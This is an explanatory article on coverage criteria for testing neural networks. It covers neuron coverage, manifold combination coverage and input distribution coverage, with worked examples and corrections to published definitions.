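# Distribution-aware coverage criteria for neural network testing, defined over learned feature spaces

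## What does it mean to test a neural network enough?

Distribution-aware coverage criteria measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a neural network. The score rises as the tests cover more of the variety in the network's training data, and under the strictest criteria an input unlike anything in that data adds nothing to the score. Researchers have proposed these criteria since about 2020 as an alternative to neuron coverage, an older group of measures based on how many of the network's internal units the tests activate. Both approaches draw on ordinary software engineering, where engineers have asked for decades when to stop testing.

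Nobody can run a sizable program on every possible input, so engineers need a rule, called a test adequacy criterion, for judging whether their tests are thorough enough. Pezzè and Young (2007) define it as a set of obligations that the tests must meet. Under statement coverage, for instance, each executable statement is an obligation, and a test suite (a set of tests) meets it by running that statement at least once. Engineers can then calculate the percentage of obligations met. Researchers had already studied such criteria for two decades when Zhu, Hall and May surveyed them in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997).

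*Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) describes adequacy as both an indicator of the quality of testing and a rule for deciding when to stop. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* puts more weight on unmet obligations, since a statement that no test has run suggests which test to write next. Some industries require coverage. For example, a European standard for space software requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality, as Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) note in *DeepGauge*. Full coverage does not prove a program correct, because a statement can work on the tested input and fail on another.

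Statement coverage and branch coverage (the share of outcomes of "if" conditions that some test triggers) are informative only because different inputs run different parts of a program. A neural network has almost no such variation. Its code is a fixed series of multiplications and additions, every neuron computes something on every input, and what the network has learned is stored in numerical weights rather than in the code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of fifteen networks, which ranged from digit recognisers to malware detectors. The inputs executed 100% of the code in every network, but drove at most about a third of any network's neurons above a set threshold, and no more than 1.5% in the three large image classifiers. This rules out code coverage as a useful measure, but leaves open whether a test suite that activates more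 neurons is better.

### Counting neurons

A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative sums into zero. A neuron with output zero has no influence on later layers, and this gives networks a loose counterpart to the statement that a program skips. Pei and colleagues built neuron coverage on that analogy. For a set of tests T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t, it is

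NC(T) = (number of neurons in N whose output exceeds t on at least one test in T) / (number of neurons in N).

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all tests" where the one here has "at least one", but the paper's experiments use "at least one". A higher threshold makes every neuron harder to cover, so a neuron coverage figure means little without its threshold.

Ma and colleagues refined the idea by recording, for each neuron, the lowest and highest output that it produces on the training data. The interval between them is the neuron's major function region, and everything below or above it is a corner-case region. Three criteria follow:

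- k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's interval into k equal sections. The score is the share of all sections, over all neurons, into which at least one test's output falls.
- Neuron boundary coverage is the share of all corner-case regions, two per neuron, that at least one test reaches.
- Strong neuron activation coverage is the same share for the upper corner-case regions alone.

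*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) includes a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, and six hidden neurons in two layers. Neurons 1 to 3 apply ReLU to 4a + b, −2b and b − a, giving outputs p, q and r. Neurons 4 to 6 apply ReLU to 2p − 7q + r, 3p + 6q − 5r and −p + 4q + 9r. Suppose the training data are the four points (0.1, −0.1), (0.1, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5). The table gives each neuron's range over those points and its output on four tests, two of which resemble the training data and two of which lie well outside it.

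| Neuron | Training range | Test (0.1, 0.4) | Test (0.1, −0.08) | Test (0, 1) | Test (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 to 2.2 | 1.9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7 to 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.92 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 0 to 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.32 | 8 | 8 |

The two familiar tests together form one suite. With a threshold of 0, every neuron is active on at least one test, so neuron coverage is 6/6. With k = 2 there are twelve sections, and the suite covers all twelve. No output leaves its training range, so neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage are both zero.

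The two remote tests also score 6/6 on neuron coverage. They reach only 3 of the 12 sections, but they reach all 6 upper corner regions and 2 of the 6 lower ones, so strong neuron activation coverage is 100% and boundary coverage is 8/12. No test can reach the other four lower regions, because they lie below zero and a ReLU neuron has no negative outputs.

So two tests suffice for full neuron coverage here, whether or not they resemble the training data. Sun and colleagues warn that a few training inputs can reach 100% coverage on real networks too. The corner-case criteria are designed to favour unfamiliar inputs, which Ma and colleagues defend by arguing that defects may also lie in the corner regions. But the definitions don't distinguish a rare, legitimate input from a meaningless one, and later experiments found that meaningless inputs do raise these scores.

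Ma and colleagues ran the 10,000 standard test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, through LeNet-4, a digit classifier with 148 neurons. Coverage was 70.4% for 1,000 sections per neuron, 9.1% for the boundary criterion and 13.5% for strong activation. They then added 10,000 adversarial images, which are altered slightly so that the network misreads them. With the most effective of four alteration methods, the three figures rose to 77.7%, 16.2% and 27.7%. They took such increases as a sign that higher coverage may be associated with a better chance of finding defects. However, the enlarged suite was also twice the size, and extra tests can never lower any of these scores.

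Neuron coverage has nonetheless become a standard reference point. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC included it among the coverage measures for neural networks in a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2020). In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) collected criteria from 89 papers, and 87.3% of these criteria depend on the tested network's internal values. (The survey divides these into white-box and grey-box criteria according to how much access the tester needs; here, white-box means both.) Surprise coverage, a prominent white-box criterion, measures how far the network's internal response to a test is from its responses to the training data, instead of measuring the activity of single neurons.

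### Training data in place of a specification

The remaining 12.7% are black-box criteria, which depend only on the network's inputs and outputs. To cover the inputs of conventional software, a tester starts from a specification. If a program takes a month and a year, the specification allows months 1 to 12, and the tester can divide the possible inputs into ordinary months, February in a leap year, and numbers that are too low or too high. An image classifier has no such specification. The only formal rule may be that each pixel value lies between 0 and 255, and nearly every image that satisfies this rule is random noise.

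In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) use the training data to supply what the specification would have. They rely on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real-world data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs. They illustrate it with dSprites, an artificial collection of black-and-white pictures of simple shapes. Each picture has 64 × 64 pixels, so the input space has 4,096 dimensions, but only five quantities generate the pictures: horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. A tester who knew those five could immediately write a sensible specification, and a test suite that spanned them would vary in ways a person would recognise.

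For most data nobody knows the list, so a model has to learn a substitute from examples, and the substitute inherits any flaws in them. If a driving dataset contains no snow, snow lies outside its distribution, although a car on the road will meet it. Studies in this field generally use "outside the training distribution" as an approximation of "invalid", meaning outside the domain the network is meant to handle. Under that approximation, snowy scenes would be wrongly treated as invalid. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, observe that a machine-learning system can go wrong because of errors in its training data as well as in its code. A criterion that learns its description of the inputs from the training data is poorly suited to revealing what those data leave out.

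### The variational autoencoder

The usual tool for learning such a map is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which extends the plain autoencoder. In a plain autoencoder, an encoder network compresses each input into a short vector, and a decoder network rebuilds the input from that vector. The two networks train together to reduce the difference between the original and the copy. The space of short vectors is called the latent space. Plain autoencoders can compress well, but their training imposes no clear mathematical structure on the latent space, so a tester has no principled way to divide it into regions or determine how much of it corresponds to realistic inputs.

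A VAE adds that structure. For an input x, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ in each latent dimension, which together describe a small bell-shaped cloud of latent vectors z, written q(z|x). The decoder works in the other direction, from a vector z to a probability distribution over inputs, p(x|z). The designer also fixes a prior p(z), the distribution that latent vectors ought to follow overall. This is normally the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension, independently. Training maximises the average, over all training inputs x, of

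E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where E is the average over vectors z drawn from the cloud q(z|x), and β is 1 in the basic version. The term with the logarithm is large when the decoder assigns high probability to the original input, so it favours faithful reconstruction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Subtracting it penalises clouds that stray from the prior.

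The two terms conflict. In a single dimension the divergence equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A cloud with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has zero divergence, but if every input receives that same cloud, the dimension carries no information. A cloud with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 carries specific information about its input, but its divergence is about 3.8. The encoder therefore tends to depart from the prior only in dimensions that help to reconstruct the inputs. Dola and colleagues trained a VAE with six latent dimensions on dSprites. Five of them visibly controlled the position, size, rotation and shape of the figure. The sixth was a noise dimension, with a divergence of 0.0014, about a thousandth of the others, and moving along it left the picture unchanged.

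The designer of a VAE chooses the prior, so the overall shape of the latent space is known in advance, and a tester can divide each dimension into intervals and calculate the probability of each region. Small steps in the latent space also tend to match small steps along the surface on which the data lie, so neighbouring points decode to similar inputs. Both properties depend on how well the VAE has been trained, and a real one may reconstruct inputs poorly or match the prior only loosely.

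### Detecting implausible inputs

An encoder maps any input, even random noise, to a latent vector, and that vector may fall in the middle of the latent space. Out-of-distribution detectors address this problem by scoring how much each input differs from the training data and rejecting those beyond a cut-off. Some detectors use a classifier's confidence, which requires labelled training data. Others use a generative model, such as a VAE, to estimate how probable the input is under the training distribution, and need no labels.

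Someone has to choose the cut-off, usually by trying the detector on data known to come from outside the distribution. For dSprites, Dola and colleagues suggest handwritten characters, pictures of clothing, blank images and random noise, all obviously different from dSprites images. A cut-off that separates these cleanly from dSprites may not do as well on slightly altered dSprites images, the kind of change many automatic test generators make.

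### Counting combinations

After dividing each latent dimension into intervals, a tester would naturally want to cover combinations of those intervals, since a network may handle small objects and rotated objects but fail on small rotated ones. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten dimensions with five intervals each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 full combinations, so a suite of 10,000 tests could cover at most about 0.1% of them.

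Combinatorial interaction testing, a long-established technique for conventional software, aims to cover combinations of only a few variables at a time. t-way coverage is the share of all value combinations of any t variables that appear in at least one test. For t = 2, ten variables with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 value combinations, for a total of 1,125. A single test sets all ten variables, so it covers 45 of these combinations, or 4%. A second test adds another 45 if it differs from the first in every variable, but only 9 if it differs in one, because the other 36 pairs repeat. Near-copies of existing tests therefore add little coverage, which is useful in a measure of variety.

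Raising t makes the criterion stricter. Three-way coverage of the same ten variables involves 120 triples and 15,000 combinations, of which one test covers 0.8%, and t = 10 requires all 9,765,625 combinations. Some combinations may also be impossible. Dola and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot be in gear unless the key is in the ignition. If the total includes impossible combinations, no suite can reach 100%, and a low score may be due as much to those combinations as to gaps in the tests.

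### Mispredictions and faults

The purpose of coverage is to help testers find out what is wrong with the network. A test input on which the network gives the wrong output is a misprediction. A fault is an underlying cause of mispredictions, such as a type of image that the training data lacked, and one fault can produce any number of them. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. A thousand photographs of clowns would then produce a thousand mispredictions, all caused by the same fault.

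Pei and colleagues point out that anyone can produce more failing images by making tiny changes to one that already fails. In their trials on MNIST, they searched for images on which similar networks disagreed, with and without the added goal of increasing neuron coverage. In one run, adding that goal cut the number of such images from 871 to 776 but raised their diversity, measured as the average pixel difference between each image and its starting point, from 238 to 283. Judged only by the number of failures, the search got worse, even though the images it found were more varied.

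Faults are harder to count than mispredictions. In conventional software, a programmer can often trace a failure to a line of code and confirm the cause by fixing that line. A neural network has no such line, so researchers usually estimate the number of faults by clustering the mispredicted inputs and treating each cluster as one fault. The count therefore depends on the clustering method. Invalid inputs complicate both counts. An image of static, for example, has no correct label in a digit classifier, so the network's output for it cannot be judged right or wrong.

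## How can coverage be counted over a learned feature space?

Once an encoder has turned each test into a short vector, a simple way to measure coverage is to divide the latent space into a grid and count the cells that contain a test. According to Dola and colleagues, Byun and Rayadurgam first proposed this in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020). Their example is a latent dimension that represents the stroke thickness of a handwritten digit. A tester can divide this dimension into three sections, for thin, medium and thick strokes, and check whether the test suite contains all three. Manifold combination coverage (MCC), named after the manifold hypothesis, divides every dimension this way and requires a test for every combination of sections.

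The first trial used a VAE with eight latent dimensions, trained on MNIST. Each dimension was divided into three sections, which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 cells. The VAE then encoded EMNIST, a larger dataset with 28,000 images of each digit. Images of a single digit covered between 14.1% and 29.9% of the cells, and all ten digits together covered 83.6%. Neuron coverage was 73.3% or 73.4% for each single digit and 73.5% for all ten, so it barely distinguished a suite of one digit from a suite of all ten.

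Byun and Rayadurgam also measured how strongly the covered items are associated with the digit in the image, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.83 for the cells of MCC, 0.42 for neuron boundary coverage and 0.13 for neuron coverage. The high value for MCC is not surprising, since a VAE tends to place similar-looking images close together, and it does not measure whether the tested network fails on any of them. Despite this strong association, the ten single-digit scores add up to 214.6%, so the average covered cell held images of about 2.6 different digits.

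### The formal definition

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, defined MCC formally. They presented the paper at the IEEE International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering, held in Wuhan in October 2021. Their version has two settings: d, the number of latent dimensions, and k, the number of bins in each dimension. The calculation has three steps:

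1. The encoder q maps each test x to a vector of d coordinates. Byun and Rayadurgam had kept only the encoder's means and discarded its standard deviations, so that an input always lands in the same place.
2. A binning function ρ replaces each coordinate with the number of its bin, from 0 to k − 1. The resulting list of d whole numbers identifies one cell of the grid.
3. The score is the number of distinct cells that the suite T occupies, divided by the number of cells in the grid:

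MCC(T) = |{ρ(q(x)) : x in T}| / kᵈ

A second test in an occupied cell adds nothing, because the set in the numerator lists each cell once.

In the short paper, the bins have equal probability, apparently under the bell-shaped prior. In the formal version, each bin of a dimension instead holds an equal share of the encoded training data. Byun and colleagues made this change because a trained VAE may not match the prior exactly.

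Suppose k is 10 and the encoded training data have a standard deviation of 0.5 in some dimension, compared with 1 for the prior. If each bin holds a tenth of the prior, the two outermost bins each contain only about 0.5% of the data, while the two innermost each contain about 19%. Bins cut from the training data each contain 10% by construction.

However, this correction works on one dimension at a time. Byun and colleagues note that the latent dimensions of a trained VAE are also correlated, and binning each dimension separately cannot remove this correlation. If two dimensions were perfectly correlated, each dimension's ten bins could hold a tenth of the data apiece, yet all the data would lie in 10 of the 100 cells.

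### A worked example

The 2021 paper includes an example small enough to draw, which the doctoral thesis *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* (Byun, 2022) explains more fully. The VAE has two latent dimensions with ten bins each, so the grid has 100 cells. The test suite contains 45 digits from a pool of 49 handwritten ones and deliberately leaves out the 2s and 6s.

The 45 tests fall into 34 of the 100 cells, so MCC is 34%. The other 11 tests landed in cells that already contained a test. For instance, two of the suite's four 1s look very similar and share a cell. With k = 2, all four 1s would share a cell, while a k above 10 might separate these two. Byun suggests choosing k to suit the testing budget, with a grid of about 100 cells for a suite of 100 tests.

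The empty cells are useful too, because the decoder can turn any point in them into an image. Some of them decode to 2s and 6s, the digits the suite lacks. The point (0.3, 0.2) decodes to a 0 drawn in a different style from the six 0s in the suite. A tester can use these images to see what kind to collect next.

A person still has to judge the decoded images, because the decoder returns an image for any point, including points in the region where 4s and 9s mix. Byun expects an image from that region to look somewhat like both digits. It may show a hard case that the suite should include, or a shape with no correct label.

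### How fast the grid grows

Two dimensions can record only coarse differences between images. Byun and colleagues used seven dimensions for each of three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and dashboard-camera images from the online school Udacity. They tried five and six bins per dimension and capped their suites at 10,000 tests.

| Bins per dimension (k) | Dimensions (d) | Cells | Most that 10,000 tests can cover |
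|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 6,561 | 100% |
| 5 | 7 | 78,125 | 12.8% |
| 6 | 7 | 279,936 | 3.6% |

Even the training data cannot fill the two larger grids. The 60,000 MNIST training images can cover at most 77% of the grid with five bins and 21% of the grid with six. The 27,046 Udacity training images can cover at most 35% and 10%.

Byun and colleagues went through a large pool of images in random order, kept an image only if it raised the score, and stopped at the cap rather than aiming for full coverage. Used this way, MCC filters out near-duplicates, but it is much less useful as a rule for when to stop testing. A suite of 10,000 tests in 10,000 different cells scores 12.8% on one grid and 3.6% on the other, and a tester cannot tell from either number whether the suite is thorough.

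Reducing the number of dimensions, d, is the obvious remedy, but each reduction makes the score less sensitive to finer features of the images. Byun and colleagues recommend finding the number at which the VAE's training loss is lowest, treating that as an upper limit, and reducing it to fit the testing budget.

### The case for ignoring the tested network

Byun and colleagues measure inputs alone, even though the purpose is to test a particular network, mainly because developers change their networks constantly. A developer or an automatic tuning program may retrain a network hundreds of times, and any change to its layers or weights can invalidate earlier white-box measurements.

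They illustrate the problem with two networks that perform equally well. One uses the sigmoid activation function, whose output is always positive, and the other uses tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. With a threshold of 0, a single input gives the sigmoid network nearly 100% neuron coverage. The tanh network scores much lower on the same tests, even though it was tested just as thoroughly.

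MCC gives both networks the same score, but that score depends on the training data and the VAE. New training data shift the bin boundaries and may call for a new VAE, which might arrange the same images differently. MCC therefore still depends on a network, but the VAE probably changes less often than the network being tested.

The other main argument is that white-box criteria require time and memory that grow with the number of neurons, tests and networks. Byun and colleagues estimate that k-multisection coverage with 100 sections would take 1.25 gigabytes to record a single test on a network of 100 million neurons. In their experiments, they measured only the last layers of the larger networks. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also cut a pool of more than a million images to about 90,000, largely because of the memory white-box criteria need.

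MCC runs each test through the encoder once and stores one cell number. But it first requires training a VAE, and the VAEs in the MCC experiments had 13 to 38 million parameters, while the tested networks had 44,000 to 967,000. MCC therefore saves computation only if testers reuse one VAE for many networks or test networks far larger than these.

Byun adds that testers can interpret an empty cell by decoding it, whereas no known technique explains how to cover an uncovered neuron. The claim about neurons is slightly too strong, since an earlier search by Pei and colleagues can produce images that activate new neurons. But the tester does not learn from this search what kind of image the suite was missing.

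MCC also works without labels, since its definition uses none, so a tester can use it while still collecting images or deciding which ones to label. Byun and colleagues applied it to regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class, using networks that predict steering angles from the Udacity images. Guo and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken in listing MCC among the criteria that depend on class labels and so do not carry over to regression.

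Byun and colleagues regard MCC as complementary to white-box testing. In their experiments, it was roughly as good as white-box criteria at finding failures and better at keeping a test suite balanced.

### Four objections

Dola and colleagues raised four objections to MCC when they proposed input distribution coverage (IDC) as an alternative. They cite only the 2020 paper and write that the idea "was not developed further", although the formal version, which partly answers some of their objections, had come out in October 2021.

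One objection to MCC is that a single noise dimension can keep it low, however varied the tests are. Dola and colleagues trained a VAE with 16 latent dimensions on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and divided each dimension into 20 intervals of equal probability under the prior. In one dimension, all the test images fell into the two middle intervals, which limits MCC to 10%.

Setting bin boundaries from the training data removes this limit, because the bins then divide the narrow range where the data lie. But position along a noise dimension means almost nothing, so two images with no visible difference can now fall into different bins and count as covering two cells. Keeping d small makes noise dimensions less likely but does not rule them out. One of Dola and colleagues' VAEs for Fashion-MNIST had six dimensions, of which only four were informative. The formal definition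 has no step for finding and dropping noise dimensions.

Dola and colleagues also object that MCC divides by all kᵈ cells, including those that no realistic input can reach. They attribute these unreachable cells to the shape of the prior. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution lie at a similar distance from the centre, so a vector that is close to zero in every dimension, or extreme in every dimension, is very rare.

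This effect is weaker when the bins have equal probability. If the dimensions are also independent, every cell has the same probability, 1/kᵈ. The cells wholly outside a region that holds 99.99% of the probability then make up at most 0.01% of the grid, because together they hold at most 0.01% of the probability.

Real VAEs depart from this ideal, and those departures matter far more. On the 6,561-cell grid of the 2020 trial, MNIST's 60,000 training images average about nine per cell. If all cells were equally likely, at most one should be empty. The training images covered only 88.8% of the grid, leaving about 735 cells empty. Setting the bin boundaries from the training data evens out the counts along each dimension, but not across combinations of dimensions, and the formal version still divides by kᵈ. The objection therefore holds, though mostly for a different reason from the one Dola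 and colleagues give.

The formal version does not address the objection about out-of-distribution inputs. An image of random static still gets a latent vector, so it can fall in an empty cell and raise the coverage score.

Byun and Rayadurgam's short paper does contain the beginnings of a filter. For monitoring a system in operation, they proposed a confidence score for a latent vector z with d coordinates:

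conf(z) = (e^(−z₁²/2) × … × e^(−z_d²/2))^(1/d)

The score is 1 at the centre of the latent space and falls towards 0 further out. In a prototype system for taxiing aircraft, it could flag unusual views of the runway. However, the score was not connected to MCC, and it would miss any invalid input that the encoder places near the centre.

Dola and colleagues consider intractability the most important objection to full combinations. One of their VAEs for CIFAR-10 had 63 informative dimensions. Dividing each into 20 intervals gives a grid of 20⁶³ cells, or about 9 × 10⁸¹. The score is easy to compute, since a computer has to store only the occupied cells, at most one per test, but any test suite would score practically zero.

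With seven dimensions, the grid is small enough for a very large test suite to fill in principle, but it probably loses detail. Dola and colleagues' other VAEs for CIFAR-10 had 11 or 25 informative dimensions, which suggests that a VAE with seven has to merge or drop some features. In 2020, Byun and Rayadurgam had mentioned another option, requiring only t-way combinations with a small t. The formal version did not include this, but Dola and colleagues made it the basis of IDC.

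## How does input distribution coverage count only plausible inputs?

Input distribution coverage (IDC), which Dola and colleagues published in April 2023, differs from manifold combination coverage in two main ways. It counts t-way combinations instead of full ones, and it checks each test for plausibility before giving it any credit. For a test suite T, the score is

IDC(T) = (number of feasible t-way combinations covered by accepted tests in T) / (number of feasible t-way combinations).

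The calculation goes as follows:

1. An out-of-distribution detector rejects tests that look unlike the training data.
2. The encoder of a VAE turns each remaining test into a vector of latent means.
3. The tester drops the noise dimensions, which leaves k informative ones.
4. A check on the vector's length rejects tests that lie unusually close to the centre of the latent space or unusually far from it.
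5. A partition function replaces each coordinate with the interval that contains it.
6. A counting tool lists every t-way combination of intervals that appears in at least one accepted test.
7. An algorithm works out how many t-way combinations are feasible, and the score is the number from step 6 divided by this total.

Like manifold combination coverage, IDC depends on the training data but not on the tested network. The total in step 7 doesn't depend on the tests either, so a tester can calculate it before collecting any.

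### Rejecting out-of-distribution tests

The filter has to come before the encoder, because the encoder would assign a latent vector even to an image of static. IDC can use any detector as the filter. Dola and colleagues mostly use likelihood regret, a label-free score that Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2020.

To calculate the regret, a trained VAE first estimates the log-probability of the test input. The encoder then trains on that input alone for a fixed number of steps to raise the estimate as far as possible. The regret is the increase in the estimate. It is small for inputs that resemble the training data, because the encoder already handles them well, and larger for unusual inputs, which leave more room for improvement.

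To set the cut-off for MNIST, Dola and colleagues used 1,000 images from each of seven outside sources, including pictures of clothing, photographs of house numbers, and random noise. They chose the cut-off with the best F-score, which combines the share of accepted inputs that belong to the distribution with the share of the distribution's own inputs that the detector accepts. For dSprites, a dataset of artificial pictures of simple shapes, the cut-off is 40.3.

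The filter either accepts a test or rejects it, with no partial credit. On dSprites, it accepts a test with a regret of 40 and rejects one with a regret of 41, so the score depends on the detector's accuracy near the cut-off. Dola and colleagues used no filter in four of their six studies, because the tests were standard test images that they assumed to be in-distribution.

### From an image to a list of intervals

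IDC represents each accepted test by its latent means alone, as manifold combination coverage does. It then removes the noise dimensions, whose KL divergence from the prior is close to zero. Dola and colleagues average the divergence over many inputs and discard any dimension that averages below 0.01. They chose this threshold by looking for gaps among the divergences of twelve VAEs, four for each of three image datasets, and by checking how widely the images spread along each dimension. They advise repeating this analysis for new data.

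Every remaining dimension is then split into the same set of intervals. The set must be symmetric around zero, and no interval may cross zero. Dola and colleagues also give each interval equal probability under the prior. If |P| is the number of intervals, interval j runs from Q((j − 1)/|P|) to Q(j/|P|), where a share s of the standard normal distribution lies below Q(s). With four intervals, the boundaries are −0.67, 0 and 0.67. With 20, the two outermost intervals lie below −1.64 and above 1.64.

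The intervals need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, because a latent dimension may mix several features or encode only part of one. Dola and colleagues accept this, reasoning that the intervals cover every dimension completely, so some interval must contain a given feature however the VAE has encoded it.

With identical intervals in all dimensions, the later counting takes little computation. But the intervals are equally likely to receive tests only if the encoded data follow the prior. Byun and colleagues dropped this assumption when they began to set bin boundaries from the training data. Dola and colleagues keep it, and advise testers to choose a VAE with a low maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

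Even if a VAE matched the prior exactly, the tests would not be spread evenly across the intervals. The prior describes latent vectors sampled from the encoder's output distributions, whereas IDC uses the means of those distributions. With an exact match, the variance of the means and the average variance of the distributions add up to 1 in each dimension. Suppose both are 0.5. If the means are normally distributed, each outermost interval out of 20 would receive about 1% of the tests instead of 5%. The problem is small in dimensions that carry precise information, where the distributions are narrow.

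### Why realistic inputs lie in a shell

IDC's other plausibility check uses the length of the latent vector, which is its distance from the centre of the latent space. The check relies on the fact that almost no samples from a high-dimensional normal distribution land near the centre, even though the probability density is highest there.

Cook (2011), in *Willie Sutton and the multivariate normal distribution*, explains this by separating density from volume. The probability of landing in a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and in high dimensions there is very little volume near the centre. In a ball with 100 dimensions, for example, 63.4% of the volume lies in the outermost hundredth of the radius. For a standard normal distribution in k dimensions, the probability of a thin layer at distance r from the centre is proportional to

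r^(k−1) · e^(−r²/2).

The first factor is the growth in volume with distance from the centre, and the second is the fall in density. Their product peaks at r = √(k − 1), which is 2 for five dimensions and about 7.9 for 63, so most samples lie in a shell around that distance.

The distribution of r is the chi distribution with k degrees of freedom. Its quantiles are easy to compute, so a tester can choose a probability and look up the inner and outer radii of a shell that a latent vector falls in with that probability. Dola and colleagues call this probability the target density and usually set it to 0.9999. IDC ignores any test whose latent vector is shorter than the inner radius or longer than the outer one.

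The table gives the radii for a target density of 0.9999, leaving out equal probability on each side.

| Dimensions (k) | Inner radius | Outer radius | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 5.00 | 4.86 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 5.22 | 4.97 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 6.11 | 5.23 |
| 63 | 5.33 | 10.79 | 5.46 |

As the number of dimensions grows, the shell becomes thinner only relative to its radius. Its thickness in the table rises slightly, although Dola and colleagues write that the shell becomes thinner. The theorem they cite doesn't imply that the thickness shrinks either. According to the course notes *Gaussian Annulus Theorem*, all but at most 3e^(−cβ²) of the probability lies within a distance β of the radius √k, where c is a constant, and this bound does not tighten as k grows. The variance of the chi distribution approaches ½, so in high dimensions a shell with 95% of the probability is about 2.8 thick.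 Cook gives the variance as 1 and so overstates the thickness as 4.

The tester has to remove the noise dimensions before this check because they would add almost nothing to the length of a vector of means but would raise k, and with it the inner radius. In the dSprites example, five of the VAE's ten latent dimensions are noise. If the tester counted all ten, the inner radius would be 0.88 instead of 0.25. Assuming that the five informative coordinates follow the prior, about 2% of realistic tests would then have vectors shorter than the inner radius, compared with 0.005% when the tester counts only those five.

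The same thing can happen to a lesser degree when dimensions are only partly informative, because the means vary less than the prior does. This hardly matters with five dimensions. With 63 dimensions and an average cloud variance of 0.5 in each, a typical vector of means would have a length of about 5.6, barely above the inner radius of 5.33. About 30% of ordinary tests would fall inside that radius and add no coverage. Whether a real VAE comes close to this depends on how wide its clouds are, which a tester can check.

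### Equal tails or the thinnest shell

Many shells can contain the same target density, because a tester can leave out more probability near the centre and less far away, or the reverse. Dola and colleagues define theirs as the thinnest of these. For five dimensions and a target density of 0.9999, they report an inner radius of 0.25 and an outer radius of 5.22.

These numbers don't fit the definition. The shell from 0.25 to 5.22 leaves out 0.005% of the probability on each side. The thinnest shell runs from about 0.20 to 5.11 and leaves out roughly 0.0015% near the centre and 0.0085% far from it, because the chi distribution rises steeply below its peak and has a longer tail above it.

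The likely reason is a standard software function. The 2023 paper says only that the radii come from the quantile function of the chi distribution. Dola's doctoral thesis, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (2023), keeps the same definition but calculates the radii with "Chi.interval". SciPy, a scientific library for Python, has a function of that name that returns a range with "equal areas around the median". The tutorial *Confidence Intervals* warns that this is not the shortest range for a lopsided distribution, and that finding the shortest one requires a separate calculation.

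The discrepancy has little practical effect. In five dimensions, the equal-tailed shell is about 1% thicker, and the two versions would give different results for about 7 in 100,000 realistic tests. But anyone who reimplements IDC from the written definition will get radii slightly different from the published ones.

### Counting the feasible combinations

An accepted test now consists of k interval numbers, one for each informative dimension. The dimensions play the same role as the variables in conventional combinatorial testing.

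If every combination were feasible, the total would be

C(k, t) · |P|ᵗ,

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t dimensions from k. Five dimensions with ten intervals each give 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 three-way combinations. For the VAE with 63 informative dimensions and 20 intervals, the total is 39,711 × 8,000, or about 318 million. That is large, but vastly smaller than the 9 × 10⁸¹ cells of the full grid.

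The minimum number of tests needed for full coverage also stays manageable. Each test covers exactly one of the |P|ᵗ combinations for any given set of t dimensions, so full coverage needs at least |P|ᵗ tests. With 20 intervals and t = 3, this lower bound is 8,000, whether the VAE has 4 informative dimensions or 63.

Dola and colleagues then restrict the total to feasible combinations. A combination fixes the intervals of t dimensions and leaves the other k − t free. It is feasible if some vector in the shell has its t fixed coordinates in the required intervals. Checking all |P|ᵗ possibilities for every set of dimensions would take a long time, so their algorithm uses two symmetries.

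All dimensions have the same intervals and, under the prior, the same distribution. The algorithm therefore counts the feasible combinations for a single set of t dimensions and multiplies the result by C(k, t). Order doesn't matter within that set either. If interval 2 in one dimension and interval 7 in another are feasible together, so are interval 7 in the first and interval 2 in the second. The algorithm checks each unordered collection of intervals once and reuses the answer. The number of such collections is

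(|P| + t − 1)! / (t! · (|P| − 1)!).

For ten intervals and t = 3, this cuts the number of checks from 1,000 to 220. For 20 intervals, it cuts them from 8,000 to 1,540. The algorithm builds each collection one interval at a time, so it can also abandon a partial collection as soon as no vector in the shell fits it. (The printed pseudocode adds to its running total only when it meets a collection for the second time. Taken literally, it would always return zero, so a line is probably misplaced.)

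Each check goes to a constraint solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a list of conditions. Calculating a vector's length involves a square root, which slows the solver down. Dola and colleagues avoid the square root by treating the squared coordinates as the unknowns. The conditions then become simple limits on each square and on their sum, which must lie between the squares of the two radii.

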